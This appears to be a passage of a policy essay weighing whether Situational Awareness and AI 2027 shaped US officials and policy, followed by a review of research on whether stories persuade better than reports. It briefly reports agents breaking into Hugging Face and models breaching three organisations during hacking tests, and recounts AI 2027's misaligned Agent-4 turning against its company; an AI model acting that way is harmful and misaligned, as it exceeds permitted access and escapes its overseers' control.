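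This is very different from loss of control as *AI 2027* describes it. Vance treats control as a principle that leaders must remember to uphold. In the scenario, everyone at OpenBrain wants to stay in control, but they fail because they can't tell what goals their system has acquired. An official who understood this might still be optimistic, but one would expect him to explain why he thinks the technical problem can be solved.

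Vance's use of the word "superintelligence" at Samford does not show the scenario's influence either. CNews' *Вице-президент США* (2026) reports that in late September Trump ordered federal agencies to use the word in place of "AI". The administration's usage therefore includes the chatbots people have now, whereas in both *Situational Awareness* and *AI 2027* the word refers to systems far beyond the best humans, which do not exist at the start of either account. Vance's claim that superintelligence will be fine is thus weaker than it sounds to a reader of either document.

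Vance's position has changed most clearly on jobs. At Samford, he said that robots wouldn't take all the jobs but could turn Americans into wage slaves in their own country, and that AI could produce extreme inequality as well as great prosperity. He hadn't raised these risks when he discussed bank tellers. He still denies that the jobs will disappear, but he now worries about who will benefit.

There are more obvious explanations for this than *AI 2027*. The speech came a month after midterm elections in which the Republicans did badly, and Vance had listed affordability among the issues that decided them. The encyclical may also have mattered. In it, the Pope warned that AI could lead to "new forms of slavery", which Vance's phrase may echo, though the similarity could be a coincidence. His administration was also facing questions it couldn't easily answer. In June, The Atlantic's *J. D.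 Vance’s AI Doctrine* (2026) looked at the effects on workers and quoted Nathaniel Persily of Stanford Law School, who wasn't surprised to find no plan and said that no country seemed to have one.

Vance is also still concerned about what AI does to people's relationships, and he now talks about it in more religious terms. In Axios' *Vance sees some "spiritual dark energy" around AI* (2026), he objects to a "burial ceremony" for a retired AI model and calls using AI for marital advice "kind of satanic". He still thinks the Church should lead. In the NBC interview about the encyclical, he said that if humanity gets through the AI age successfully, it will be in large part because of the moral leadership of the Pope and the Church. Zeale's *Vance calls Pope Leo's new encyclical very profound* quotes him at length on this.

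Far more is known about Vance's view of the encyclical than about his view of *AI 2027*. He publicly praised the encyclical by name and said that the Pope was the right person to lead on the subject. Christopher Hale, a guest on PBS's *Pope Leo warns AI should be disarmed in manifesto on potential dangers*, took the Pope to be calling for regulation and contrasted this with Vance's speech in Paris. Four months later Vance was still resisting regulation. If a text that he called profound, from the head of his own Church, didn't change his position, his passing remark about *AI 2027* is weak evidence that the paper did.

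### How good is the evidence for other readers?

The claims about other politicians are vaguer. In its video, 80,000 Hours says *AI 2027* got the attention of "politicians in Washington", but its example is the clip of Vance. For *Situational Awareness*, the evidence is Fortune's unattributed sentence about policymakers and the post by Ivanka Trump, who held no office.

A politician's own statement is the best evidence that they read at least some of a paper, since nobody else can know for certain. It is weaker evidence of how much they read or understood, because people tend to overstate this. A named witness can be more useful here. For example, an aide who gave an official the full text and discussed it with them afterwards could describe which parts the official questioned or misunderstood, and others could check the aide's account.

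Anonymous reports deserve less weight than named ones, but still deserve some, because officials do talk to journalists on condition of anonymity. An anonymous report would be some evidence if it gave the agency, the rough date and how the text arrived. Fortune's sentence about policymakers includes none of these details.

A politician's vocabulary is the weakest evidence of what they have read. A senator who talks about an intelligence explosion or a Manhattan Project for AI may have read Aschenbrenner, but may just as easily have heard the phrase from a lobbyist, a constituent or another senator. Both ideas are older than his essay. Vance's case requires a much smaller inference, because he said he had read a paper and only its title has to be inferred.

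Transcripts of congressional hearings and Hansard, the record of debates in the British Parliament, are better sources than press retellings for finding politicians who have read these works, because they preserve the name, date and exact words. But staff write many of politicians' questions and speeches, so a citation may show only that an assistant had read the document. A citation by an expert witness shows only that the committee has heard of it. The most informative evidence would be a politician's objection to a particular step in the argument, such as the jump from automated coding to superintelligence within a year, because that is hard to make from only a title and a one-line summary.

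## Did the documents change any policy?

Officials can read and praise a document without letting it change their policies. Showing that *Situational Awareness* or *AI 2027* changed a policy means showing that the policy would have been different without it. Nobody can test that directly, but four kinds of indirect evidence can help.

Timing is the easiest evidence to check. A document can't influence a decision that came before it, and it is unlikely to influence officials who have already finished drafting. But good timing proves little, because many other things also happened before any given decision. Distinctive borrowed wording is stronger evidence. If a bill used Aschenbrenner's word "unhobbling", its drafters had probably read him or someone who had read him. The phrase "Manhattan Project" is too common to support that conclusion. Testimony from the officials who made the decision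 can show where an idea came from, although they sometimes forget or prefer to present the idea as their own. Finally, a match between a text and a policy is weak evidence of influence if officials already had other strong reasons to act.

Claims about a document's influence can also refer to different effects. The document might get officials to discuss a subject they used to ignore, change what they believe about it, or change a law or budget, which is what most people mean by policy. Officials may discuss a subject for years without changing their minds, or become convinced but lack the votes or money to act.

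### The Commission's call for an AGI programme

The best candidate for an effect on policy is a recommendation from the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC), which Congress created in 2000 to report on the security implications of trade with China. The Commission can only advise. In November 2024 all twelve commissioners approved USCC's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024), which makes 32 recommendations and ranks ten as the most important. The first of the ten is that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to and acquire AGI.

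The Commission suggested that Congress give the executive branch money and broad authority to sign multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data centre companies. It also suggested that the defence secretary give the goods needed for AI development a "DX rating", which obliges suppliers to fill those orders before others.

This looks a lot like Aschenbrenner's "The Project", and the dates allow for influence. The report is current to 11 October 2024, about four months after the essay came out and 16 days after Ivanka Trump recommended it. But the chapter on technology draws on a hearing, USCC's *Current and Emerging Technologies in U.S.-China Economic and National Security Competition* (2024), which took place on 1 February, four months before the essay came out. The other five hearings that year covered consumer products, the Middle East, trade and investment, and military questions. The commissioners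 also received briefings, some of them classified, from agencies and outside experts. A commissioner could easily have come across the essay over the summer.

The recommendation's wording shows little sign of borrowing from Aschenbrenner's essay. It has no endnote and none of the essay's distinctive features, such as a count of progress in orders of magnitude, a forecast of AGI by 2027, or a warning that the laboratories leak secrets to China. The recommendation appears in USCC's *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024), a chapter whose discussion of chips, cloud computing, models and data does not mention Aschenbrenner. The first 111 of its more than 600 endnotes do not mention him either. The words "situational awareness" appear only in their ordinary military sense, in a passage about Chinese commanders.

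The rest of the chapter doesn't prepare the reader for the recommendation to race to AGI either. On the day the report was published, the journalist Garrison Lovely pointed out in *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race* (2024) that it mentions AGI only in the sections recommending the race. He added that it contains no evidence for a commissioner's claim to Reuters that China was racing towards AGI. The chapter's own sources put Chinese companies at least a year behind American ones in generative AI, or at least two years according to the chairman of Alibaba.

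Lovely also found basic errors. The Commission refers to "ChatGPT-3", a product that never existed, and defines AGI both as matching human abilities and as surpassing the sharpest minds at every task, which is superintelligence. He took the mistakes as a sign that the drafters didn't understand the subject well. They are also slight evidence against Aschenbrenner's influence, since staff working closely from his essay, with its step-by-step comparison of GPT-2 and GPT-4, would have been less likely to make them. But the commissioner who proposed the programme may not have written the chapter.

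That commissioner was apparently Michael Kuiken. In an interview with Axios (2025) three months later, he recalled telling his colleagues "when I put this idea on the table" that they should assume China could surprise them at any time and should not wait for the intelligence agencies to warn them. He also thought it critical for the United States to get to AGI first. When Axios asked about loss of control, he accepted that there were risks but said he would rather the American government had this capability than the Chinese government. He didn't mention Aschenbrenner. This interview is the best testimony available, but it is only weak evidence that the essay didn't influence him, because Axios published an edited excerpt that doesn't include a question about where he got the idea.

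USCC, whose job is to assess the risks China poses, also plausibly could have reached its position without Aschenbrenner's help. It opens its technology chapter by arguing that whichever country leads in key technologies, especially those that reward the first mover, will tip the balance of power. It applies this reasoning to quantum computing and biotechnology as well as AI. Several laboratories had publicly said for years that they were trying to build AGI, and Kuiken told Axios that this was where everyone seemed to be headed. Kuiken also described the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme as contracts with industry, which is a looser model than "The Project", in which Aschenbrenner expects the state to absorb the laboratories.

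In the summary of Gladstone AI's 2025 report on a national superintelligence project, Harris and Harris cite the Commission's recommendation and the essay in consecutive sentences, but they don't claim that one led to the other. They give the recommendation only as an example of growing calls for government involvement. The essay probably didn't prompt their own project either. They had spent twelve months on it by April 2025, so they began about two months before Aschenbrenner published, and they say they have worked on AI and national security since 2020.

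The essay had circulated so widely by October 2024 that at least one of the twelve commissioners had probably heard of it, so some effect on the agenda is plausible. But there is no good evidence that it changed any commissioner's beliefs, and a recommendation does not by itself create a law or provide funding.

### What became of Aschenbrenner's proposals?

The broader question is whether governments did what Aschenbrenner wanted. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* (2026), an essay on a personal blog, compares his forecasts with events up to 21 May 2026 and rates him highly on technology and energy. For example, he expected models that spend much longer thinking about a problem, and OpenAI released one about three months after he published. He also expected electricity to hold back the American build-out, which later became a common view in the industry. His political record is much worse. The table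 lists the main items, and the last row is from Harris and Harris.

| What Aschenbrenner proposed or expected | What had happened |
|---|---|
| The leading laboratories join a national AGI project by 2027 or 2028 | No merger. The companies still competed, though defence contracts were growing |
| Congress spends trillions on computing power and electricity | No such spending. Stargate, a $500 billion plan, came from OpenAI and its partners |
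| Stricter export controls keep advanced chips from China | The government scrapped a broad export rule in May 2025. In December Trump said Nvidia could sell China powerful chips if the government took 25% |
| The most important data centres stay out of the Gulf monarchies | In November 2025 the government approved 70,000 advanced chips for an Emirati and a Saudi company |
| Democracies form a coalition to develop AGI | Separate deals with individual countries |
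| Laboratories protect their secrets to a military standard | By April 2025 most had improved somewhat, but not enough to stop China |

Some of Aschenbrenner's deadlines run to 2028 or later, so these results are provisional. The items also mix advice with prediction. He thought a national project was desirable and that it would happen anyway once officials saw what AI could do.

The nearest thing to a Manhattan Project was the Genesis Mission, which Trump ordered in November 2025. The order compares the mission to the Manhattan Project and directs the Department of Energy's national laboratories to use AI to speed up science. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* notes that the mission matched Aschenbrenner's rhetoric but not the institution he had in mind, because OpenAI and its rivals stayed private and separate. The Commission and many others had already made the same comparison, so it can't show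 who influenced the order.

Events after May 2026 moved somewhat closer to his picture. *The best AI bill yet may not get far*, an issue of Transformer's weekly AI policy newsletter, reports that Trump signed an order that sets up voluntary government testing of the most advanced models and gives the government early access to models with advanced cyber capabilities. Senior officials had reportedly discussed taking shares in the major AI companies. The National Security Agency was reportedly using Anthropic's Mythos model for offensive cyber operations, possibly with Anthropic staff working inside the agency.

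If this continues and the government takes over the laboratories in 2028, Aschenbrenner would deserve credit for foreseeing it, but not necessarily for causing it. In his account, alarming demonstrations, attacks or accidents force officials to act, and they would presumably do so even if nobody had written the essay. The failures in the table are similarly ambiguous evidence about his influence. Officials who approved chip sales to China may never have read him, or may have read him and cared more about revenue and diplomacy. Either way, the government moved in the opposite direction from his advice on export controls.

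### US policy after Vance read AI 2027

Vance told Douthat in May 2025 that he had read *AI 2027*. At the time, the White House was drafting a national AI strategy and Congress was debating whether to stop states from regulating AI. If the paper had affected what the administration did, one would expect to see it first in the strategy or the debate.

The White House published the strategy, *Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan*, on 23 July 2025, two months after the interview. *AI 2027* did not prompt the plan, which Trump had ordered in January with a deadline of 180 days. Public comments closed in mid-March, before the scenario came out, but the drafters still had more than three months in which they could have read it.

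Some of the plan would please a reader worried by *AI 2027*. It calls for research into how AI systems work and how to control them, government evaluation of advanced models, and closer work with companies to protect their technology from theft. None of these ideas was new when *AI 2027* appeared in April 2025. The Biden administration had set up an institute to evaluate models in 2023, and Aschenbrenner had written at length about theft. Most of the plan is about moving faster, with fewer rules, more data centres and more exports of American AI. It includes nothing like the committee's decision about Agent-4 in *AI 2027*. The plan's title also fits poorly with the scenario, whose "race" ending kills nearly everyone.

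The fight over state laws offers even less evidence that the documents changed policy. In May 2025 House Republicans put a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation into a budget bill, and on 1 July the Senate voted 99–1 to remove it. Marsha Blackburn, the Republican senator who led the effort to remove it, said the moratorium would let big technology companies exploit children, artists and conservatives. Those concerns are enough to explain her vote, and they don't involve superintelligence. In December 2025 Trump signed an order telling the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, so the administration had not accepted that states should fill the gap.

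A more interesting candidate is the 269-page draft of a federal AI bill that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released in mid-2026. Transformer called it the most serious AI safety bill yet. For three years, it would block state laws on the development of AI models, but not laws on how people use them. In exchange, it would give the federal testing centre $100 million a year and require the leading developers to hire licensed outside auditors. The auditors would judge whether a company was doing enough about catastrophic risks and following its own safety rules. An aide to Trahan said the final version would also require companies to do what the auditors considered necessary.

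This addresses a problem that *AI 2027* dramatises, which is that OpenBrain's leaders have strong reasons to accept reassuring evidence about their model. But state legislation is a simpler explanation for the bill. Its transparency rules resemble laws in California and New York, and its auditing rules go further than a bill that Illinois had just passed. There is no sign that it borrowed anything specific from the scenario. The draft was also a long way from becoming law. House Democrats signalled strong opposition before the midterms, and Republican leaders were reportedly sceptical.

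Trump's order on testing models is a better way to judge Vance's influence, because the administration was openly divided over it. Trump pulled the order at the last minute, then signed it a week later. Transformer reported the signing as a victory for Susie Wiles, the chief of staff, Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, over David Sacks, who had tried to stop it. It did not name Vance among the winners. If *AI 2027* had made him an advocate of oversight, one might expect him to be included, although a short news item could easily leave out a vice president who worked in private.

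The order also had a more immediate cause in Anthropic's Mythos model. Dave Kasten, a policy specialist quoted by Transformer, complained that Anthropic had used Mythos internally for about a month before the government knew. *AI 2027* describes similar conduct by its fictional company, OpenBrain. The scenario may have helped some officials see the problem coming, but by 2026 they had a real model to worry about, and a fictional one probably added little to their concern.

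### Amodei's essay and the hacking incidents of 2026

Essays sometimes get a quick response from powerful people, and this is more likely when the author runs an AI company. On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published "We Must Pace the Frontier". He proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that companies coordinate on the pace of progress, and that governments cooperate globally. Anthropic committed to the outside evaluators without waiting for anyone else.

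Altman and Musk replied within days. ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development...* (2026) reports that Altman, the head of OpenAI, agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" and promised to match the commitment on evaluators. Musk wrote, "Dario is right." Altman's reply is better evidence of influence than anything available for *Situational Awareness* or *AI 2027*, because he publicly used the essay's phrase and accepted a specific proposal from it.

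Even so, the essay alone probably doesn't explain the reply. In July, OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking ability. Later that month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes how the company paused some of its training in August. On 9 September, three days before Amodei's essay, OpenAI called for mandatory national regulation, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (2026). Altman was already slowing some work and asking for rules that would also bind his competitors, so he must have found it fairly easy to welcome a rival's offer to accept outside evaluators.

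Amodei's position probably mattered more than his writing. He could promise something on behalf of Anthropic, and his competitors had to consider how refusing would look. Aschenbrenner and Kokotajlo had no company to commit. Altman would probably still have answered if Amodei had made the same offer in a two-line post, but probably not if an unknown researcher had published the same essay. The essay may still have mattered for the details, because it gave the companies a common phrase and a concrete first step when they needed both.

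Governments responded less warmly. By 14 September Trump had rejected guardrails for AI, saying the only one the country needed was a strong and smart president (Axios, *Trump says a strong, smart president is the only "guardrail" AI needs*, 2026). On 23 September Altman of OpenAI and Amodei of Anthropic briefed the UN Security Council. The briefing put AI on the Council's agenda, but after that summer the two men hardly needed an essay to get a hearing.

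On 29 September Trump and six technology companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, signed an accord at the White House. The Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) describes the accord's main elements as internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. The auditor somewhat resembles Amodei's outside evaluators, but Obernolte and Trahan had put auditors in their draft bill months earlier. Amodei's essay mainly argued for limiting the pace of AI development, which none of the three elements does, and Trump vowed the same day never to "stifle" AI.

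In October Trump named Jay Clayton to lead a new "Super Intelligence Force". But the administration's public message had not become noticeably more cautious by 1 December, when Vance gave his reassuring speech at Samford.

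## Does a vivid story persuade better than a report?

Experiments suggest that a story usually persuades people better than no message, but they haven't shown that it works better than a good report on the same subject. A story's clearest advantage is that people remember it longer. Most of this evidence comes from students and online volunteers who read or watched something short. Few of the experiments involve officials, and none appears to test *AI 2027*. The experiments are still useful because they can separate causes that occur together in a case like Vance's.

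### The absorbed reader

Psychologists often explain why stories persuade by pointing to transportation, a reader's absorption in the story. Green and Brock (2000), in *The Role of Transportation in the Persuasiveness of Public Narratives*, describe it as a blend of attention, mental imagery and feeling. They expected absorbed readers to argue back less, to experience the events almost as if they had lived them, and to care about the characters.

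They tested this on undergraduates at Ohio State University. In three of their four experiments, students read a nine-page true story in which a psychiatric patient stabs a little girl to death at a shopping mall. The students then answered questions about things the story only implied, such as how common stabbings are, and rated their own absorption. In the largest of the three, with 274 students, the more absorbed half scored 11.56 on an index of perceived violence and the less absorbed half 10.78. That is about 0.3 standard deviations. (A standard deviation measures how widely people's answers spread. By convention, a difference of 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.)

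This is only a correlation, and students who already feared violence might have found the story more gripping. Green and Brock tested that possibility with another 50 students, whose beliefs they had recorded five to nine weeks before the reading. The earlier beliefs did not predict who became absorbed.

In one experiment, 69 students went back through a story they had read and circled "false notes", meaning anything that contradicted a fact or didn't make sense. The more absorbed half circled about four each, and the less absorbed half more than ten. Students who enjoy hard thinking did not find more false notes than the others, so an official's intelligence may not be much protection. But the direction of cause is uncertain here too, because a reader who keeps noticing mistakes will find it hard to stay absorbed.

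The best causal evidence comes from the fourth experiment, in which 258 participants were tested using a three-page story about a boy and his dog stranded on an iceberg. Some students read it normally. Others had to look for words too hard for a fourth-grade reader, which made them less absorbed. On a seven-point scale of agreement with beliefs the story implies, mostly about loyalty, normal readers averaged 4.86, those looking for hard words averaged 4.65, and students who hadn't read the story averaged 4.50. The story therefore changed beliefs, but less so when readers had another task. Officials usually do have another task, so someone who reads *AI 2027* to find out what it means for their department may be closer to the students looking for hard words than to a person reading for pleasure.

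Green and Brock also told some students that the story was fact and others that it was fiction. The label made no difference to how absorbed the students were and little difference to their beliefs. This suggests that a disclaimer on the front page of a scenario may not weaken its effect much, although calling events invented isn't quite the same as calling a forecast uncertain.

The quality of the story did seem to matter. The mall story, which comes from a bestseller, scored between 70 and 75 on Green and Brock's 15-to-105 absorption scale, while a story that researchers had used in experiments scored about 60. When Green and Brock kept the length and much of the imagery of the mall story but had the girl giggle at a clown instead of being murdered, absorption fell from 74 to 62. These results make it more plausible that Alexander's rewriting of *AI 2027* helped hold readers. They also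 suggest that imagery has less effect when little is at stake in the plot.

### Stories about the reader's own life

Absorption may matter less than whether readers can see the danger affecting their own lives. Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The As-If Machine*, using a system that helps people write a story about themselves in a possible future. One experiment, with 1,007 adults, was about cuts to science funding, which in the story leave the participant waiting 14 months to see a specialist. The other, with 894, was about a cyberattack on satellites. The researchers compared people who wrote these stories with people who read an expert-written story on the same topic and people who used the system to write about something unrelated.

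Writing about themselves made people feel closer to the risk than reading the expert's story did, by 0.36 standard deviations for science funding and 0.38 for satellites. The effects on policy attitudes differed much more, at 0.16 standard deviations for science funding and 0.54 for satellites. For science funding, the attitude effect was 0.32 among people who knew little about the subject and close to zero among the rest.

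In a further analysis, Ashkinaze and colleagues found that most of the effect they could explain came through making the risk feel closer, and that the system increased absorption only in this way. This is only suggestive because they did not assign closeness at random, and writing a story is also a more active task than reading one. The expert's text was also a story, so the experiments don't show whether a story works better than a report, but they do show that two treatments of the same risk can differ a good deal in effect even when both are stories.

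Most readers of *AI 2027* won't find their own role in the plot, but senior officials can find their own jobs there. If a story persuades more when it is close to the reader's own situation, the scenario may work better on officials than on the public. The cyberattack Vance imagined when he spoke to Douthat is rather like the satellite exercise, though he seems to have come up with it himself.

Personal stories don't always have much effect, though. *AI-Generated Letters from the Future* (2026) describes a randomised test in which American parents received AI-written messages about climate change, presented as letters from the future. The paper reports clear limits to what personalised messages can achieve, even when people become more emotionally engaged. It concludes that making a distant problem feel near may take more than emotional vividness.

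### What people remember the next day

Stories affect beliefs for longer than statistics do. In *Stories, Statistics, and Memory*, Graeber, Roth and Zimmermann (2024) ran controlled experiments in which participants judged, for example, how likely a product's reviews were to be positive. Some had seen a tally of many reviews, and others had read one reviewer's account. The statistics changed beliefs more at first, but their effect faded by 73% over a day, compared with 32% for the stories.

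After a day, a statistic therefore keeps 27% of its effect and a story 68%, so the statistic has to start out about two and a half times as strong to have the larger effect by then. This would matter to an official who reads something on Sunday and has to decide on Wednesday. It would matter less if a staff member presents the figures at the meeting, as good staff usually do.

In a summary for RIETI, a Japanese economics institute, the same researchers warn that people can hold on to false beliefs if they are strongly influenced by unrepresentative stories. Musolff, Roth and Zimmermann (2026) found that people were more confident in beliefs they had formed after a false story than after false figures, although those beliefs were further from what a rational person would conclude. The effect also appeared among people who said the story hadn't influenced them. Officials' own accounts of what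 persuaded them may therefore be unreliable.

It is unclear how well this carries over to *AI 2027*, which contains both a story and many numbers, and nobody seems to have asked its readers what they remember. If the pattern holds, they would remember Agent-4 and the committee's vote long after they had forgotten how much Agent-1 sped up research.

### Stories against silence, stories against numbers

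Meta-analyses, which pool the results of many experiments, appear to disagree about how well stories persuade. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in what the stories are compared with.

Stories are fairly persuasive compared with no message or an unrelated one. Braddock and Dillard (2016), in *Meta-analytic evidence for the persuasive effect of narratives*, found a correlation of 0.17 between exposure to a story and beliefs that fit it (37 studies, 7,376 people), and 0.19 for attitudes. These correlations are equivalent to effects of 0.3 to 0.4 standard deviations. Rahmani, Montano and colleagues (2025), in *The persuasive effects of narrative entertainment*, pooled newer experiments on film, television and radio. They found an average effect of 0.24 standard deviations on attitudes, beliefs, behaviour and other outcomes combined, across 63 comparisons with no message or an unrelated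 one.

These results show that stories can persuade, but a plain report might have worked just as well. Judging whether Kokotajlo's team should have written a story requires comparing the two.

Studies comparing stories with statistics give mixed results. *The differential impact of statistical and narrative evidence* (Zebregs, van den Putte and colleagues, 2015) found that in health campaigns, statistics had more influence on beliefs and attitudes, while stories had more influence on intentions. This suggests that statistics may better suit a forecast, which is meant mainly to change what people believe, though an advocate who wants officials to act might prefer a story. *Narrative Versus Statistical Evidence in Environmental Persuasion* (Choi, Chen and Guo, 2025) reports something similar for environmental messages. Stories raised people's sense of risk and their intention to act, while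 the effect of statistics on attitudes depended more on the circumstances.

In another meta-analysis, covering 61 papers, whether anecdotes or statistics persuaded better depended on emotional involvement. Anecdotes had more influence when the threat was severe, concerned health or affected the reader personally, and statistics had more when it was mild or affected other people. The threat in a scenario where AI kills almost everyone is severe, which would seem to favour the story, but involvement also depends on the reader. An official who regards AI as a matter of chip exports may feel detached from the ending of *AI 2027*, and one who takes the scenario for science fiction may feel even more detached.

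A meta-analysis of 14 studies is more favourable to stories. It found that a single story changed attitudes and intentions more than a non-narrative message, both immediately and after a delay, but that neither was better at changing beliefs. *The persuasive effects of narratives* (Ma and Nan, 2025) reviewed 30 systematic reviews and concluded that stories have an overall advantage, but that the evidence is mixed when they are compared with statistics.

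Rahmani and colleagues separately analysed 14 experiments that compared a story with a non-narrative message containing equivalent information, which is the closest match to comparing a story with a report. The stories did better by 0.23 standard deviations on average, but the plausible range ran from −0.13 to 0.60, so the true advantage could be zero. The estimate for beliefs was almost exactly zero. An advantage of 0.23 over a plain message is about as large as the effect of a story compared with no message, which, taken literally, would mean that plain messages have no effect. That is hard to believe, and it is more likely that 14 experiments are too few to give a precise answer.

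Rahmani and colleagues suggest that the main advantage of stories may be that more people choose to watch them. A story that is no more persuasive per person can still change more minds if it reaches more people. Participants in several of the experiments enjoyed the story more than the plain version, but none of the direct comparisons let people choose whether to watch, so the suggestion remains untested. It does fit the history of *AI 2027*. A retelling of the scenario by 80,000 Hours got 8.9 million views, and the supplement on computing power probably would not have attracted a hundredth of that.

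The medium also seems to matter. *Impact of narratives on persuasion in health communication* (Shen, Sheer and Li, 2015) pooled 25 studies with 9,330 people and found a correlation of only 0.06 between narrative and persuasion, or about an eighth of a standard deviation. Stories in audio and video had significant effects, but printed ones did not. Print can work, since Green and Brock's students read their stories on paper and were affected. Still, the pooled result is a reason not to apply findings about films to a long text on a website. It is also some reason to expect the video of *AI 2027* to persuade more than the text, at least among people who watch to the end.

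A story can also weaken a good argument. In *Strategic Storytelling* (2020), Krause and Rucker gave 397 American adults facts about an invented mobile phone. Some participants got strong facts (the phone survives a fall of 30 feet) and others got weak ones (it survives a fall of three feet). Half read the facts alone, and half read a story that contained them. The story made the weak facts more persuasive and the strong facts less so. Krause and Rucker think this is because a story leaves people less able or willing to evaluate the facts in it.

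If this applies to AI forecasts, whether the scenario format helped depends on how strong the evidence was. The story might have persuaded readers better than AI 2027's five supplements if they would have found the supplements thin, but worse if they would have found them convincing. The finding may not apply, though, because a phone is a minor purchase and its facts take a few seconds to understand. Few officials would have read the supplements anyway, so without the story most of them would probably have read nothing.

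### Legislators and mayors

Officials may respond differently from students because they hear from people with an agenda every day, answer to voters, and have staff who look for weak points in proposals.

*How Narrative Focus and a Statistical Map Shape Health Policy Support Among State Legislators* (2016), by Niederdeppe, Roh and Dreisbach, describes an online experiment with 496 participants in which American state legislators read about food deserts, areas where it is hard to buy fresh food. Some read a story about one person and others a story about a whole community, with or without a map showing how common food deserts are across the country.

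The story about one person, presented without the map, did worst. It led these legislators to make more counterarguments than the other versions did, and to have fewer thoughts that supported its message. The theory of transportation would predict the opposite. Adding the map cancelled this disadvantage, but it made no difference to the story about a community. Perhaps a politician who reads about a single unlucky person immediately wonders whether the case is typical, and the map shows whether it is.

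*AI 2027* is closer to the story about a community, because it follows companies and governments and has few individual characters. It also surrounds the story with numbers, as the map did. This evidence suggests that combining the two makes sense for an audience of politicians. However, food deserts already exist and can be mapped, while a map can't show how common misaligned superintelligence is.

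The best evidence that research can change what officials do comes from experiments in Brazil that didn't use stories. In *How Research Affects Policy* (2021), Hjort, Moreira and colleagues worked with 2,150 municipalities. In one experiment, they offered mayors and other officials the results of policy evaluations. The officials were willing to pay for the results, changed their beliefs in response and put more value on studies with larger samples. In another, the researchers invited some mayors to a short conference session about research on sending taxpayers reminder letters. Learning about the research made a mayor's municipality 10 percentage points more likely to adopt the policy.

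This result means more than a change of attitude on a questionnaire, because the municipalities changed their policy. It shows that plain evidence can influence officials when it is brief and someone presents it in person. It does not show that plain evidence persuades better than a story, since no mayor heard a story about tax letters instead. The policy was also unusually easy to adopt. A reminder letter costs little, provokes little opposition and is within a mayor's power, and researchers had already tested it. By contrast, *Situational Awareness* proposes a national AGI project, while *AI 2027* makes no specific proposal. A vice president convinced by either one would still have to work out what to do and persuade many other people to do it.

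The Brazilian result is a strong reason for an author with a specific request to brief policymakers directly. Aschenbrenner's reported conversations with policymakers and the AI Futures Project's tabletop exercises may have resembled the mayors' session more than either text did.

### What has been tested on AI risk?

Experiments on AI risk messages are recent, and they mostly use shorter and plainer material than *AI 2027*. The largest study, *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025), reports three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, as a cause of present-day harm or as a benefit. The catastrophic headlines made people more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation.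 Participants were much more worried about the immediate harms throughout.

This counts against the common complaint that talk of extinction distracts the public from more pressing problems. But the "narratives" in these experiments were ways of framing the subject in a headline, without characters, dates or a plot. The experiments show that a few words can raise concern about catastrophe, but they didn't test what 50 pages of story would add. Attention may also work differently in government, where two subjects can compete for the same hour of committee time.

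In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts, most of them academic researchers. Each expert read one of four short passages, assigned at random, and rated their agreement with nine statements about AI risk before and after reading. One passage came from Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, which Field chose as a vivid and emotionally resonant scenario of the near future. The others were a passage by the AI researcher Stuart Russell, an older warning about technology by the computer scientist Bill Joy, and a *Wired* article that mentions neither AGI nor extinction.

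This design can compare how persuasive the passages are but can't explain any difference, because Aschenbrenner's and Russell's passages differ in argument, style and the writer's fame as well as in vividness. Only about 28 people read each passage, too few to detect a modest difference. The sample may also be unusual, because about a tenth of the 1,090 people Field emailed replied.

The answers Field collected before the reading are more informative about the audience. Of the experts he surveyed, 42% agreed that AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about, although 77% thought technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Most had never heard of "instrumental convergence" or knew only the name. It is the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same intermediate ones, such as keeping themselves running. The least concerned experts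 were also the least familiar with such ideas. Field concludes that people communicating AI risk should start by explaining the basic concepts. Concern might instead lead to familiarity, since worried people read more about what worries them. But if Field is right, a clear explanation of why Agent-4 turns against OpenBrain could matter more than the drama that follows.

Two projects use longer or richer material but don't compare a story with an argument. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) mainly tests whether describing AI in human terms changes people's views. It includes a "Doomsday" packet of articles on severe risks to check that one reading session can shift opinions at all. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed the audience of a book talk at Harvard on 11 March 2026. People who attend such a talk are probably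 more open to its message than the average official, and a before-and-after survey can't separate the effect of the speaker from that of the discussion.

No one appears to have run an experiment in which officials read *AI 2027*, *Situational Awareness* or any other long account of AI risk, or to have compared *AI 2027* or its video with a plain version of the same forecast, even among students. Lifland may well be right that the format worked, but the existing experiments used stories about malls, icebergs and satellites, so they support his view only by analogy.

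### Which ingredient persuades?

*Situational Awareness* and *AI 2027* combine four things that could each persuade an official: the form of a story, vivid detail, clear prose and a credible author. The experiments separate the effects of some of these better than others.

Story form has received the most attention. Krause and Rucker presented the same facts with and without a story, and the 14 comparisons in Rahmani and colleagues come close to this. In Green and Brock's word-hunting experiment, both groups read the same story, so the experiment tested the effect of absorption, not of choosing a story over a report.

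A report can be vivid without telling a story. It can describe a flooded street or include a photograph, and the legislators' map was vivid in its way. Across 27 articles that compared vivid with pallid messages, vividness improved attitudes by about 0.3 standard deviations, which is at least as large as most estimates of a story's advantage over a plain message. Some of the persuasiveness that people credit to the plot of *AI 2027* may therefore come from concrete details that a report could also include, such as the 200,000 copies of Agent-3.

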